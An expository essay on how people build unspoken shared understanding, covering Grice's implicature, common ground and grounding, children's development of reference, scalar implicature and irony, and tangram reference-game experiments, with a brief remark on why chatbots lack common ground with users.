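# Why people find it hard to share an intuitive understanding, and why it is harder still between people and machines

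## What it means to understand each other without saying everything

People put only part of what they mean into words. The listener infers the rest from the situation, the history they share with the speaker, general knowledge and a sense of what a reasonable person would mean. Philosophers and linguists study this as part of pragmatics, which deals with how people use language in particular circumstances. Psychologists study it by recording conversations. It also matters to engineers, because a machine that takes instructions in ordinary language has to infer the missing part too.

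Most of the time nobody notices the filling-in. An example from the philosopher Paul Grice, in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), gives an idea of how much there is of it. A driver stands beside a car that plainly isn't going anywhere and tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol. The passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." To make any use of this, the driver has to supply at least the following:

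- The passer-by took his remark as a request for help, although he only stated a fact.
- A garage, in this sense, is a place that sells petrol.
- This one is probably open and has petrol to sell.
- The corner is near where they are standing, and the garage is close enough to walk to.
- The passer-by means to be useful and isn't joking.

Grice spelled out only that the garage would be open and have petrol. The other items are just as necessary, and the list could be longer.

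### What a speaker implies

Grice coined the word *implicature* for what a speaker means beyond the literal words and expects the listener to infer. His account of how listeners infer this starts from what he called the cooperative principle, which is that people in a conversation expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires at that point. He grouped the maxims under this principle into four sorts. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner).

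The driver can now reason that a remark about a garage would be irrelevant if the garage were shut or had no petrol. Nothing suggests that the passer-by has stopped cooperating, so the passer-by must think that the garage is open, or at least may be, and must expect the driver to work this out. Similar reasoning works when a speaker breaks a maxim on purpose. Grice imagined a teacher whose reference for a candidate in philosophy mentions only excellent English and regular attendance at tutorials. The teacher obviously knows more than that, and the reader concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy.

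Grice uses "cooperative" as a technical term, and Davies (2000) argued that writers on language tend to confuse it with the everyday word. The teacher is cooperating with the reader in Grice's sense, but is not being kind to the candidate.

An implicature can be false even when what the speaker says is true. There may be a garage round the corner, as the speaker says, but it may not be open, as he implies, because it closed down last year. Often there is also no single right answer to what a speaker implied. In another of Grice's examples, somebody asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker may be implying that the friend is the sort of man who gives in to temptation, or that his colleagues are crooks. Grice accepted that in such cases the implicature is an open-ended list of alternatives.

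Grice also listed what a listener relies on to work out an implicature: the ordinary meaning of the words and what they refer to, the cooperative principle and its maxims, the context, and background knowledge. The last item on his list is that all of this is available to both parties, and that both know or assume it is. Much of the later research grew out of that item.

### Common ground and grounding

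*Common ground* is what the parties to a conversation know or assume, and take each other to know or assume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates why the second condition matters with the example of Betty, who will be in town tomorrow. If she emails Fred and Barney separately, both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If she sends one email to them both, her visit becomes common ground, and Fred can say "Shall we take her to lunch?" without explanation.

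The philosopher Robert Stalnaker made common ground central to the study of conversation in the 1970s. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, traced the term to lectures Grice gave in 1967. On his account, common ground in the simplest case is what everyone in the conversation believes, believes that everyone believes, and so on. But people can also assume something for the sake of the conversation, or pretend to. They can also add to the common ground without announcing it. When Alice says she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport, Bob may not have known she had a sister, but he normally accepts it without comment.

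The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes personal common ground, which comes from experiences that particular people have had together, from communal common ground, which comes from belonging to the same community. Two paediatricians who have never met can discuss their work at once, because each assumes the other has the training. But they can't refer to "that place we had lunch", because they have no shared experiences.

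No one can inspect common ground directly. In *Using Language*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (1996) imagines looking at a shell on a beach with his son. Clark assumes they both take it for a snail shell, while his son assumes they both take it for a conch. Each acts on his own belief about what they share. They discover the mistake only if Clark later mentions "the snail shell" and his son asks which snail shell he means.

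People catch such mistakes in conversation by *grounding*, which means checking and showing that something said has been understood well enough for the purpose at hand. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, give an example from a collection of recorded British speech. Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "have a car?" He says "yeah", and she says "no". On their analysis, Alan has only presented his question when he finishes the sentence. He succeeds in asking it once Barbara accepts it by giving evidence that she understands. Here the evidence is her "no", which makes sense only as an answer.

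People look for positive evidence of this kind, according to Clark and Brennan, and are not content with the mere absence of complaints. It can be an "uh huh" or a nod, a fitting next turn, or simply continued attention. How much of it they want depends on what is at stake. The standard is understanding "sufficient for current purposes", so a listener who is taking down the identification number of a book repeats it aloud, while one who is hearing a story may only murmur. Partners also share out the labour. A speaker who can't think of a good description will often offer a poor one with a questioning tone and let the listener help, because that costs the two of them less than a perfect sentence would have cost the speaker alone. (How partners come to accept a description is a subject of its own.)

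In AI research, "grounding" often means tying words to things in the world, as when a robot connects the word "cup" with an object in front of its camera. Here the term has only its conversational sense, which is largely unrelated.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge a person uses but has not put, or cannot put, into words. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a face among thousands but can't say how. They ride bicycles, knead dough and speak their native language with little idea of the rules they are following. The sociologist Harry Collins has since divided tacit knowledge into kinds, some easier to spell out than others.

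This differs from implicature. Grice held that an implicature counts as conversational only if a listener who grasps it by intuition could in principle replace the intuition with an argument. The driver can explain why he set off for the garage, whereas a baker may be unable to explain what her hands are doing. So "unspoken" covers both things that people leave out because saying them would waste time and things that they could not say if they tried, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

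### The regress, and the way round it

*Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (Clark and Marshall, 1981) works through a central puzzle about common ground, using a story about a cinema. The Roxy is showing a different Marx Brothers film every night. The early edition of the newspaper lists *A Day at the Races* for tonight, and Ann and Bob discuss it. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Ann then asks Bob whether he has ever seen the film showing at the Roxy tonight, meaning *Monkey Business*. Will Bob know which film she means?

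If only Ann has seen the correction, Bob won't know which film she means. Suppose Bob has seen it too, and Ann knows this, but Bob doesn't know that she has seen it. He knows the right film but thinks Ann still has the wrong one in mind, so he will probably take her to mean *A Day at the Races*. Now suppose Bob has also noticed Ann's pencil mark beside the correction, and Ann saw him notice it without his realising. Each knows the right film and knows that the other knows it. But Bob thinks Ann believes he hasn't seen the correction, so he may again settle on the wrong film.

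Each repair adds a layer ("Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows"), and Clark and Marshall showed how to always construct another story in which the newest layer fails. Full mutual knowledge would therefore need infinitely many layers. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce had already described this endless series at the start of the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Ground in Pragmatics*. But people use phrases like "the film at the Roxy tonight" within a few seconds, and are usually understood.

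Perhaps people check a few layers and stop. Even that would be a lot to check, because with *n* people, four layers come to *n* + *n*² + *n*³ + *n*⁴ separate propositions about who knows what. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the totals as 30 for two people, 120 for three, 340 for four, and over 11,000 for ten. Clark and Marshall did find that people who had to interpret such stories seemed to reason through some of the layers, with more trouble as the stories grew more complicated, but they doubted that people normally do this. They remarked that anything beyond the fourth layer could be wiped out by "one glass of decent sherry". They also cited a study in which no more than half of twelve-year-olds could describe even simple cases of one person thinking about another's thoughts about them, although children of six to eight already use phrases like "the dog" appropriately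 much of the time. They admitted that this evidence was far from conclusive, since the study asked children to talk about the layers explicitly.

Their preferred answer came from the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) contains what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes as the first full philosophical analysis of the subject. Instead of checking layers, people look for a shared basis. Call the basis *b* and the fact in question *p*. Then *p* is common ground for a group if:

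1. everyone in the group has reason to believe that *b* holds;
2. *b* gives everyone reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe that *b* holds;
3. *b* gives everyone reason to believe that *p*.

Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them, and each sees the other look at it. The scene is *b*, and *p* is that there is a candle on the table. Ann sees the candle and sees Bob looking at it, so she can conclude that he knows it is there. If he is as rational as she is, he has concluded the same about her, and she can conclude that too. They could keep deriving further layers indefinitely, but they don't need to. Lewis, as Clark quotes him, called this a "chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning".

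Clark and Marshall sorted the bases people use by how much each person has to take on trust.

| Basis | Example | What a person has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Being present together | The candle on the table | Both are paying attention at the same time, and both are rational |
| Earlier talk | "I bought a candle", then "the candle" | The above, and that the listener understood and remembers |
| Association | "I bought a candle, but the wick had broken off" | The above, and that people in their community know candles have wicks |
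| Belonging to a community | The date of American independence, between two educated Americans | Both know that they both belong, and everyone who belongs knows the fact |

When people have weaker evidence of what they share, they have to make stronger assumptions. It also isn't always clear who belongs to a community. Ann may be sure that Bob is an educated American and much less sure that he is a psychiatrist.

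Clark and Marshall's evidence that people really work this way was largely indirect. They pointed out that the types of expression in language match the kinds of basis for common ground: "that" with a gesture for things in view, "she" or "the candle" for things already mentioned, and proper names for what a whole community knows. This fits their proposal, but it doesn't show what goes on in a speaker's head. Philosophers still disagree about whether common ground has infinitely many layers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common ground rejects the objection that people would never finish checking the layers, since a short formula can represent an endless series. It considers it a more serious problem that nobody seems to have infinitely many beliefs. On the entry's reading, Lewis avoids this problem because he was describing reasons to believe, and people can have reasons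 for beliefs they never form.

People find common ground easily when they are in the same place, share a past or belong to the same group. Without these, they have to work for it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science argues that chatbots are at a serious disadvantage here. They have no childhood, hometown or profession, and the only community an English-speaking chatbot shares with its users is that of English speakers. A nuclear physicist will wonder whether she can mention leptons to a chatbot as she would to a colleague. It may know a great deal about them, but she has no ordinary basis for assuming so.

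### A claim in three parts

Unspoken understanding may be slow to build, may carry over poorly from one setting to another, and may be hard to convey to machines. These are separate claims, and one can be true while another is false, so the first two do not prove the third.

Shared understanding can take time to develop, whether that means the years a child needs or the time two adults need to get used to each other. But some common ground forms at once, as when two people look at the same candle or discover that they are both paediatricians. Researchers need to measure how much shared understanding develops only with time.

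Intuitive understanding is tied to particular partners and settings. Personal common ground, unlike communal common ground, is tied to partners by definition. To find out which kind people rely on, we can change the partner or the setting and see how much has to be rebuilt.

Intuitive understanding is hard to convey to machines, and the possible reasons call for different remedies. People may be unable to write down what they know. The machine may lack access to the situation its user can see. Or it may have all the information it needs but fail to check what the user meant. Only the last is a failure of grounding, and a machine could overcome it without having lived a human life.

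## Children learning what is meant but not said

Psychologists can most easily study whether unspoken understanding is slow to build by testing children, who start with very little of it and can be tested at every age. Researchers have concentrated on four abilities: following and directing other people's attention, describing things so that a partner can find them, working out that "some" usually implies "not all", and recognising irony. Most babies can follow another person's gaze before their first birthday, but some thirteen-year-olds still miss irony.

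### Attention in the first year

A baby watches a toy on a string that his mother is holding. She sets it moving, and he smiles and looks back and forth between the toy and her face. *Developmental Trajectories of Joint Attention and Behavioral Request in Infancy* gives this as a typical case of joint attention, in which two people coordinate their attention to the same thing. Joint attention is the earliest common ground that children have, and it is similar to the example of Ann and Bob's candle.

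Children learn in stages to understand what people mean but don't say. Infants follow a person's gaze to nearby things from about three months, according to *Moving developmental social neuroscience toward a second-person approach*. Between 10 and 12 months, they learn that people see with their eyes, and they stop following a person's head turns when the person's eyes are closed or covered. At about the same age, they begin to point things out just because they find them interesting. Scaife and Bruner, who started this line of research in 1975, found that most infants aged 8 to 10 months and all those aged 11 to 14 months followed an adult's gaze.

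The psychologist Michael Tomasello regards the change at about nine months as a revolution, because children then begin to refer to things other than themselves and the person they are with. *The SocialAI School* (2023), which draws on his work, describes an experiment by Behne and colleagues in which an adult hid a toy and then pointed to the hiding place. Children aged 14 months used the gesture to find the toy. Word learning develops from the same early abilities. Carpenter, Tomasello and colleagues (1998) followed 24 infants from nine to fifteen months and found that they understood steadily more words as they grew older.

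Researchers disagree about how much these babies understand about other minds. A baby may look at the right toy without knowing what his mother sees. *Who Leads and Who Follows?*, a study of infants playing with their parents at 5 and 15 months, reports that even at 15 months, infants looked at the parent's face first in fewer than half of the cases where they followed the parent's attention. They may have been watching the parent's hands. The hiding game is harder to explain this way, because the toy is out of sight and the child has to work out why the adult is pointing at a plain container.

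### Describing a thing so that someone else can find it

Two-year-olds already know something about the limits of pointing. In experiments, O'Neill and Topolovec had children of this age tell a parent which of two out-of-reach objects had a sticker in it. The researchers moved the objects so that pointing could sometimes single one out and sometimes could not. The children named the object more often when pointing alone would have been ambiguous.

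Glucksberg, Krauss and Weisberg set a much harder test in 1966. A director described a series of unusual shapes, and a matcher had to put the same shapes in the same order from the descriptions alone. Four- and five-year-olds did this badly. But when other children of that age got their own descriptions back soon afterwards, they chose the right shapes. The descriptions seemed to mean something only to the child who made them, as the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget would have predicted. He thought that young children were egocentric and did not try to take the hearer's point of view.

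Asher (1978), in *Referential Communication*, collected reasons to doubt this. The children may have just remembered which description went with which shape. To check, Asher and Oden gave children pairs of words and asked for a one-word clue to one word of each pair. Children who got their clues back at once could pick the right words from memory, even without a clue. Among others who got theirs back two weeks later, only those whose clues made sense to an adult could use them. So the clues that made no sense to adults had no private meaning for the children either. Preschool children also spoke differently to a blindfolded listener than to one who could see, which they would be unlikely to do if they ignored listeners altogether.

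Asher thought that younger children often failed to compare the thing they were describing with the alternatives. "Water" is a natural clue for "ocean", but it doesn't help a listener tell "ocean" from "river". In an experiment by Asher and Parke, second-, fourth- and sixth-graders all did almost perfectly when the two words were dissimilar, but the second-graders did little better than chance when the words were similar.

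Children also get better when they have a helpful partner. In *Parents scaffold the formation of conversational pacts with their children*, Leung, Hawkins and Yurovsky (2020) studied *conceptual pacts*, temporary agreements between particular partners on how to describe a thing. Adults form these pacts easily in games where one player describes a figure and the other picks it out. Krauss and Glucksberg had found little sign of them between children of five and six, and even ten- and eleven-year-olds did less well than adults. Leung and her colleagues paired 63 children, aged four, six and eight, with a parent. Parent and child took turns describing ten abstract black figures, each shown four times, while the other chose between two pictures.

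Even the four-year-olds and their parents started well above chance and improved from round to round, but the parents did a good deal of the work:

- Pairs with a four-year-old took about one more turn per figure than pairs with an older child.
- When the child was describing, about 44% of parents' replies to four-year-olds contained a question. For six- and eight-year-olds the figures were 28% and 31%.
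- The words a child was using by the last round were more likely to have come from the parent than the other way round, and this difference was largest for the youngest children.

*Learning to Talk* (Leung, 2023) reports two further experiments in which children's ability to understand descriptions changed relatively little with age. Younger children had more trouble producing descriptions, and theirs were more idiosyncratic and took less account of the other pictures on the screen. Two young children together may therefore fail because neither comes up with a good enough name to begin with.

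But young children can succeed at a simpler version of the game. In *Preschoolers can form conventional pacts with each other* (Boyce, Sparks and colleagues, 2025), 51 pairs of four- and five-year-olds played it together, without an adult partner. They were 85% accurate and often used descriptions similar to their partner's. *Preschoolers can coordinate with each other to communicate about novel referents*, a larger version of the study, reports 81% accuracy among 82 pairs. Because the task was easier, these results don't show that the 1960s findings were wrong, but they do show that researchers were too quick to conclude from those findings that children of this age cannot agree on a name at all.

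Older children also have trouble keeping track of what a particular partner knows. *Do You Know What I Know?* (Branigan, Bell and McLean, 2016) reviews research in which half of six-year-olds and a fifth of nine-year-olds failed to describe something unambiguously at the first attempt, for example asking for the "red one" when several things were red. Six-year-olds kept using a name they had agreed on with a partner and chose afresh with a new partner, but four-year-olds did not distinguish between old and new partners. Pairs of seven- and eight-year-olds working through a maze sometimes settled on the same phrase, such as "where you started", but meant different places by it. A substantial minority of thirteen-year-olds did no better on such tasks than seven- and eight-year-olds.

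Branigan and her colleagues had children aged eight to ten describe figures repeatedly to one child and then to another. The second child had taken part in the first conversation, overheard it, or been absent. The describers had some idea of what the second child could have known and adjusted the length of their descriptions to match, but they did not consistently adjust whether they spoke of "a" thing or "the" thing.

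### From "some" to "not all"

In these games the speaker chooses the words and the listener has to find a picture. A listener may also have to notice a word the speaker could have used but didn't. Suppose Kermit has eaten every cake on the table, and someone who watched him says, "Kermit ate some of the cakes on the table." *Early ERP Evidence for Children's and Adult's Sensitivity to Scalar Implicatures* uses this example to illustrate a kind of test that researchers often give to children. An adult might reason as follows.

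1. In strict logic, "some" is compatible with "all". If Kermit ate every cake, he did eat some.
2. "All of the cakes" would have been just as easy to say, and more informative.
3. Speakers normally give as much information as the conversation requires. This is Grice's maxim of quantity.
4. So the speaker presumably does not believe that Kermit ate all the cakes.
5. The speaker watched, and so has an opinion on the matter. She must therefore believe that he left some.
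6. She means "some but not all". The table is empty, so what she has said is wrong, or at least a poor description.

Linguists call this a *scalar implicature*, because "some" and "all" lie on a scale from weaker to stronger, as do "or" and "and", "might" and "must", and "start" and "finish". The fifth step is easy to overlook. If the speaker had seen only part of the table, the listener could conclude that she didn't know about the rest, but not that any cakes were left. *Development of Quantitative and Temporal Scalar Implicatures in a Felicity Judgment Task* explains that some theorists think grammar supplies the "not all", without the listener reasoning in this way.

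A child who works out only the literal meaning of a sentence will accept it if that meaning is true. Noveck (2001) asked children of eight to ten to judge sentences such as "Some giraffes have long necks," which is literally true but implies that some giraffes don't. *Some Pieces Are Missing* reports that the children accepted such sentences as true 89% of the time, compared with 41% for adults. Other researchers have since found the same tendency in several languages and with word pairs other than "some" and "all."

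By Noveck's numbers, children make the inference surprisingly late, since they have been talking for years by the age of eight. But the adults also accepted two in five of the sentences. The sentences are true, and nobody in the experiment had any reason to talk about giraffes' necks. A person judging them must decide whether the question is about the facts or the wording, and children and adults may decide differently.

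### Do children miss the inference or let it pass?

This possibility led to a dispute over what the acceptance rates measure. Papafragou and Musolino (2003) found that five-year-olds, too, usually accepted a weak statement when a stronger one was true, such as that someone had started a task he had finished. When the researchers changed the experiment to make its purpose clearer, the children rejected more of these statements. This result is hard to explain if five-year-olds simply cannot make the inference.

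Katsos and Bishop (2011) argued in *Pragmatic tolerance* that children notice when a speaker says too little, but don't consider it serious enough to call the speaker wrong. If the only choices are "right" and "wrong", a child who thinks a statement is true but not very good has no way to say so. In one of their three studies, five- and six-year-olds could instead give the speaker a small, medium or large reward. They tended to choose the medium one for descriptions that were true but said too little, as adults did.

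Children's own use of "all" and "some" supports the same conclusion. *Complex Inferential Processes Are Needed for Implicature Comprehension* describes an Italian experiment in which children aged about three and a half to five and a half told the researchers what had happened to the characters in a story. They used "all" correctly 95% of the time, and never used "some" when they meant the whole group. But this may be easier than it seems, because a child who sees that every character did something only has to find the word that fits best, without asking why somebody else chose a weaker one.

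Tolerance therefore explains part of the gap between children and adults, and perhaps most of it. But as Katsos and Bishop pointed out, the usual tasks cannot distinguish a child who draws the inference from one who only senses that the speaker could have given more information. A child who gives Kermit's observer a middling reward has noticed that "all" would have been better, but she may not have concluded that the speaker believes there are cakes left.

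### Irony

Irony requires more of the listener because the speaker says something she plainly does not believe. *The Development of Mandarin-Speaking Children's Comprehension of Irony* gives the example of someone who arrives extremely late for a meeting and is told "You are really punctual". He has to compare the remark with what happened, see that the speaker also knows he is late, and recognise the remark as criticism. The paper also describes research on educational television, which found that children who missed the irony in descriptions of unfamiliar objects could form false ideas about them, and that later corrections did not always help.

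A typical test uses short stories. In *Understanding of ironic and literal utterances in 4–9-year-old typically developing children* (Oshchepkova, Kartushina and Kovyazina, 2025), 267 children saw cartoons in which a parent reacted to something, and chose an emoji to show whether the parent was being literal or ironic.

Researchers disagree about when children begin to understand irony. *Irony and Perspective-Taking in Children* puts the lower limit in experiments at around six, with possible signs of understanding at three or four, but some studies found poor understanding at eight and even at thirteen. Results vary partly because studies use different materials and researchers differ in what they accept as understanding. According to *Children's Comprehension of Irony*, six-year-olds can notice that an ironic remark doesn't fit the situation and can recognise what the speaker intends, but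 in other studies most children failed until about nine. Children understand similes and metaphors earlier than irony.

### How long it takes, and why

| Ability | Age at which children manage simple cases | Age at which some still have trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Following and directing attention | 9 to 12 months | Second year |
| Describing things for a partner | 2 years for familiar objects, 4 to 5 for strange shapes | 13, in complicated tasks |
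| "Some" and "not all" | 3 to 5, in their own speech | 8 to 10, when judging sentences |
| Irony | About 6, perhaps earlier | 9, and in some studies 13 |

Children take a long time to use unspoken understanding reliably, but they have some of it much earlier. Their ages alone cannot explain the delay, because a ten-year-old has had more conversation than a four-year-old and also more time to develop memory and reasoning.

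Training experiments separate the two better, because a child's general abilities hardly change in an afternoon. In one experiment Asher describes, children watched someone think aloud about clues, rejecting each one that fitted both words, and then practised doing the same. They gave better clues than children who had only practised, and still did a month later. When Matthews and colleagues (2007) gave two- to four-year-olds feedback on their descriptions, the descriptions improved, and the improvement carried over to a different task. In an experiment by Sonnenschein, Whitehurst and Marcantel, just rewording the request helped. Kindergarten children did poorly when asked to tell a listener about one of two triangles, but well when asked how it differed from the other. They could see the difference and had the words for it, but hadn't realised that the listener needed to hear it.

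Teaching has limits too. Asher's trained children were good at recognising effective clues, but only about 40% of the clues they gave were effective. They probably lacked the vocabulary and general knowledge to think of better ones, and an hour of practice cannot supply those.

The evidence for general cognitive growth is weaker. In *Why Is Theory of Mind Important for Referential Communication?*, Sidera, Perpiñà and colleagues (2016) tested 46 children aged six to ten as they built models together. Children who were better at reasoning about other people's thoughts differed in how they asked for clarification and gave information. But the sample was small and the result is a correlation, so children may instead learn about other people's thoughts by talking to them. Similarly, Leung cites a finding that the number of conversational turns between parents and children aged four to six predicts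 the children's language skills, but parents may talk more with children who already talk well.

A single maturing ability is also unlikely to explain all of these skills. In the naming games, children understood good descriptions before they could produce them, but they used "some" correctly years before they objected to its misuse. Exposure, vocabulary and knowing what a task calls for explain much of the delay in describing things. Estimates of when children understand irony range from age three to thirteen, and nobody has yet separated the effects of experience on this skill from those of growing up.

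## Two people naming shapes that have no names

Young children managed the naming game only in an easy version or with a parent's help. Adults can play the hard version well, and psychologists have used it since the 1960s to study how two people come to agree on names. The players start with no agreed names for the shapes, so researchers can count how many words they use to reach each agreement.

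### Twelve cards and a screen

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) describe the best-known version in *Referring as a collaborative process*. They seated two Stanford students at separate tables with an opaque screen between them. Both students had the same 12 cards, each showing a tangram, a black figure made from the seven pieces of an old Chinese puzzle. Some of the figures look vaguely like people or animals, but none has an accepted name.

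The director's cards lay in two rows of six. The matcher had hers in a different, random order, and the director had to get her to rearrange them to match his. He went through the positions one at a time, and they could both talk as much as they liked. The experimenters then told them about any mistakes, shuffled the cards and had them start again with the same 12 figures. Each of the eight pairs did this six times, taking about 25 minutes in all. They got only 2% of placements wrong.

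Directors needed fewer words as the trials went on. They averaged 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure on the first trial, and 8 words and about one turn on the sixth. The biggest drop came between the first and second trials.

The conversations also became simpler. In a "basic exchange", as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs called it, the director says which figure goes in a position, the matcher says "okay", and they move on. The table shows how often basic exchanges happened, how often the matcher asked for more description, and what one director called one figure.

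| Trial | One director's description of one figure | Basic exchanges | Matcher asked for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" | 18% | 36% |
| 2 | "the person ice skating that has two arms?" | 55% | 12% |
| 3 | "the person ice skating, with two arms" | 75% | 8% |
| 4 | "the ice skater" | 80% | 3% |
| 5 | "the ice skater" | 88% | 1% |
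| 6 | "the ice skater" | 84% | 3% |

This example is tidier than most, because the director needed only one turn each time. More often, the matcher helped to make the description.

### How two people accept a description

Older theories treated a speaker much like a writer with a distant reader. On this view, the speaker chooses a phrase that picks out the right thing, says it, and is done. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs thought real conversations rarely work this way. In one that Wilkes-Gibbs recorded, a man says "That tree has, uh, uh", his partner says "tentworms", and he says "Yeah", so it took both of them to refer to the tentworms.

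In their own model, the partners go through a cycle:

1. One partner, usually the director, *presents* a description, *x*.
2. The other judges it. She can *accept* it by saying "okay", or just by letting the conversation continue. She can also reject it, or put off her decision with a hesitant "okay".
3. If she hasn't accepted it, one of them changes it. A *repair* corrects *x*. An *expansion* adds a further detail *y*, which makes the description *x* + *y*. A *replacement* drops *x* in favour of a different description, *z*.
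4. They return to step 2 with the new version, and continue until they both accept one.

One director called a figure "the rabbit", and the matcher answered only "uh". He expanded the description by adding that the rabbit was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down, and she said "okay". Another director described a person carrying something that stuck out to the left, like an upside-down hat. His matcher asked whether he meant the guy "pointing to the left again". He said yes, and on the next trial he used her description instead of his own.

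Directors did not always trust an "okay" either. In 35% of placements on the first trial, they or their partners went back to check after an acceptance ("You've got that one, right?"). By the sixth trial, this had fallen to 5%.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argued that directors start with imperfect descriptions because partners try to minimize the work they do together, from the first attempt to the final acceptance. Older theories assumed that speakers use as few words as will identify the thing. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's account, an imperfect description is worth offering when the speaker has no time to think of a better phrase, when the right one is too long to take in at once, or when he doesn't know what his partner will accept.

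Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs tested this idea against the older theories by looking at how the length of descriptions changed within each trial. As the matcher places more cards, fewer are left to confuse, so the descriptions should get shorter towards the end. They shortened by about 4.6 words from each position to the next on the first trial, but by only 0.4 words on the sixth. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs took this as a sign that directors were by then relying on names they had already agreed on rather than on comparisons with the remaining cards. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a director who is using eight words per figure can't cut another 4.6 at every step.

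### What the partners agree on

The partners agree on a way of seeing the figure as well as on a phrase. Directors compared the figure to something it looked like, such as an ice skater, in all but 17 of the 576 placements. On the first trial they often listed geometric parts too, such as a diamond on top of a square, but by the last trial 77% of the references relied on the comparison alone. "Ice skater" covers the head, the arms and the raised leg in one idea, so the partners have only one thing to accept.

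Brennan and Clark (1996) called such agreements conceptual pacts. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025) explains that people tend to keep to a pact even when they no longer need so much detail. For example, two people who have been saying "the tall red vase" because there was also a short one may go on saying it after the short one has gone, although "the vase" would now do. They can also drop an agreed name without discussion if the task changes and another name fits better.

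Pacts draw heavily on what the partners shared before they met. "Ice skater" works because both students speak English and know what skaters look like. In a pilot experiment, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs used pictures of six common animals instead of tangrams, and many directors said things like "the zebra" right away, so there was hardly anything to negotiate. A pair thus adds only a little in 25 minutes to the common ground they already have.

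### Speakers need some sign that they are understood

Practice alone does not seem to explain why directors shorten their descriptions. Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer ran early versions of the game in the 1960s. In one of their examples, a speaker began with "an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and ended up with "martini". People who spoke into a tape recorder did not shorten their repeated descriptions as much as people with a listener who could reply. Galati and Brennan (2010) treat a long first description as provisional, and note that it gets shorter after the listener has accepted or changed it.

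In *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019), Hawkins, Frank and Goodman repeated the experiment online with far more people. They analysed 83 pairs, who typed messages to each other instead of speaking. After each choice, the director saw which figure the matcher had picked, and the matcher saw the right answer. Directors again used fewer and fewer words. Three-quarters of the matchers sent a message in the first round, but only 4% did in the last. Nearly half of all matchers' messages contained a question mark.

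Directors also shortened a description more if the matcher had chosen correctly the last time that figure came up than if she had chosen wrongly. The result on one figure did not affect how much they shortened the description of the next, so they were not simply being more careful after an error. They seemed to keep track of which descriptions had worked.

Hawkins and his colleagues also had enough pairs to compare the names that different pairs used. Each pair's descriptions became more consistent from round to round, but less like those of other pairs. Many directors first mentioned several features of a figure and later kept one, as when "person raising their arms up like a choir singer" became "choir singer". Other pairs settled on "ghost", "flying" or "angel" for the same figure. Directors were most likely to keep words they had used for only one figure in the first round, which makes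 sense because those words distinguished it from the others. The researchers left out eight pairs who kept getting the figures wrong and seemed to be guessing or rushing, so these results describe people who were making an effort.

### Listening in is not enough

Outsiders who listen to a naming game do worse at picking out the figures than the original matchers, which suggests that the names are more than words attached to pictures. Schober and Clark (1989) had outsiders listen to a game and pick out the figures themselves. Those who heard the game from the beginning did better than those who started with the third round, according to *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, by Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues.

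The model suggests this is because the director stops explaining once *his partner* has found the figure. An overhearer who is still looking for it can't ask for another hint. In the words of *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024), partners "actively construct mutual understanding", while overhearers "only passively consume the product". Overhearers may also pay less attention, since nobody expects an answer from them. In *Remembering conversation in group settings*, 60 participants recalled conversations after a short delay. Overhearers recalled less than speakers and addressees did, and were worse at remembering who had said what.

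But people outside a pact can often understand it. Boyce and her colleagues showed people single exchanges from 40 naming games and asked them to choose the right figure out of 12. They were right 62% of the time, compared with the 8.3% expected from guessing. An AI model that matches text with images also beat chance, though it did worse than people. Descriptions from the last round tended to be slightly harder to understand than those from the first. The more a description resembled what other people had said in the same kind of game, the more easily outsiders understood it. Clark and Schaefer found in 1987 that overhearers could often identify the figures even when pairs tried to hide their meaning.

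An outsider can therefore often guess what "the ice skater" means. Still, pairs who talked to each other did much better than 62% and made almost no mistakes.

### A new partner

In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) tested what happens when a director has to start again with a new matcher. Thirty-two directors played six rounds with one matcher and then six with another, using the same 12 figures throughout. The second matcher had spent the first six rounds in one of four places. The table shows how much the directors said before and after the change.

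| Where the second matcher had been | Words per figure, last round with first matcher | Words per figure, first round with second matcher | Time for that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent at the director's table, seeing the figures and hearing everything | 8.8 | 15.4 | 70 seconds |
| In the next room, seeing the figures and hearing everything on a monitor | 11.3 | 22.6 | 128 seconds |
| In another room, busy with an unrelated task | 8.2 | 30.4 | 196 seconds |
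| Behind the director, hearing everything but not seeing the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 | 217 seconds |

Directors lengthened their descriptions for every newcomer, but by very different amounts. With a newcomer who knew nothing, they went back to phrases like "someone who looks like" and largely gave up phrases like "the ice skater". None of them seems to have announced a name for later use, such as "Let's call this one the stair climber from now on". Their experience helped in the first round with the new partner, when they needed about 30 words per figure, compared with 41 in the first round with the original partner. After that, they used almost as many words as they had at the same stage with the original partner.

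Hearing the descriptions without seeing the figures did not help newcomers. They took about as long as those who had heard nothing, and directors used even more words with them. A name like "the stair climber" is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the figure looked like.

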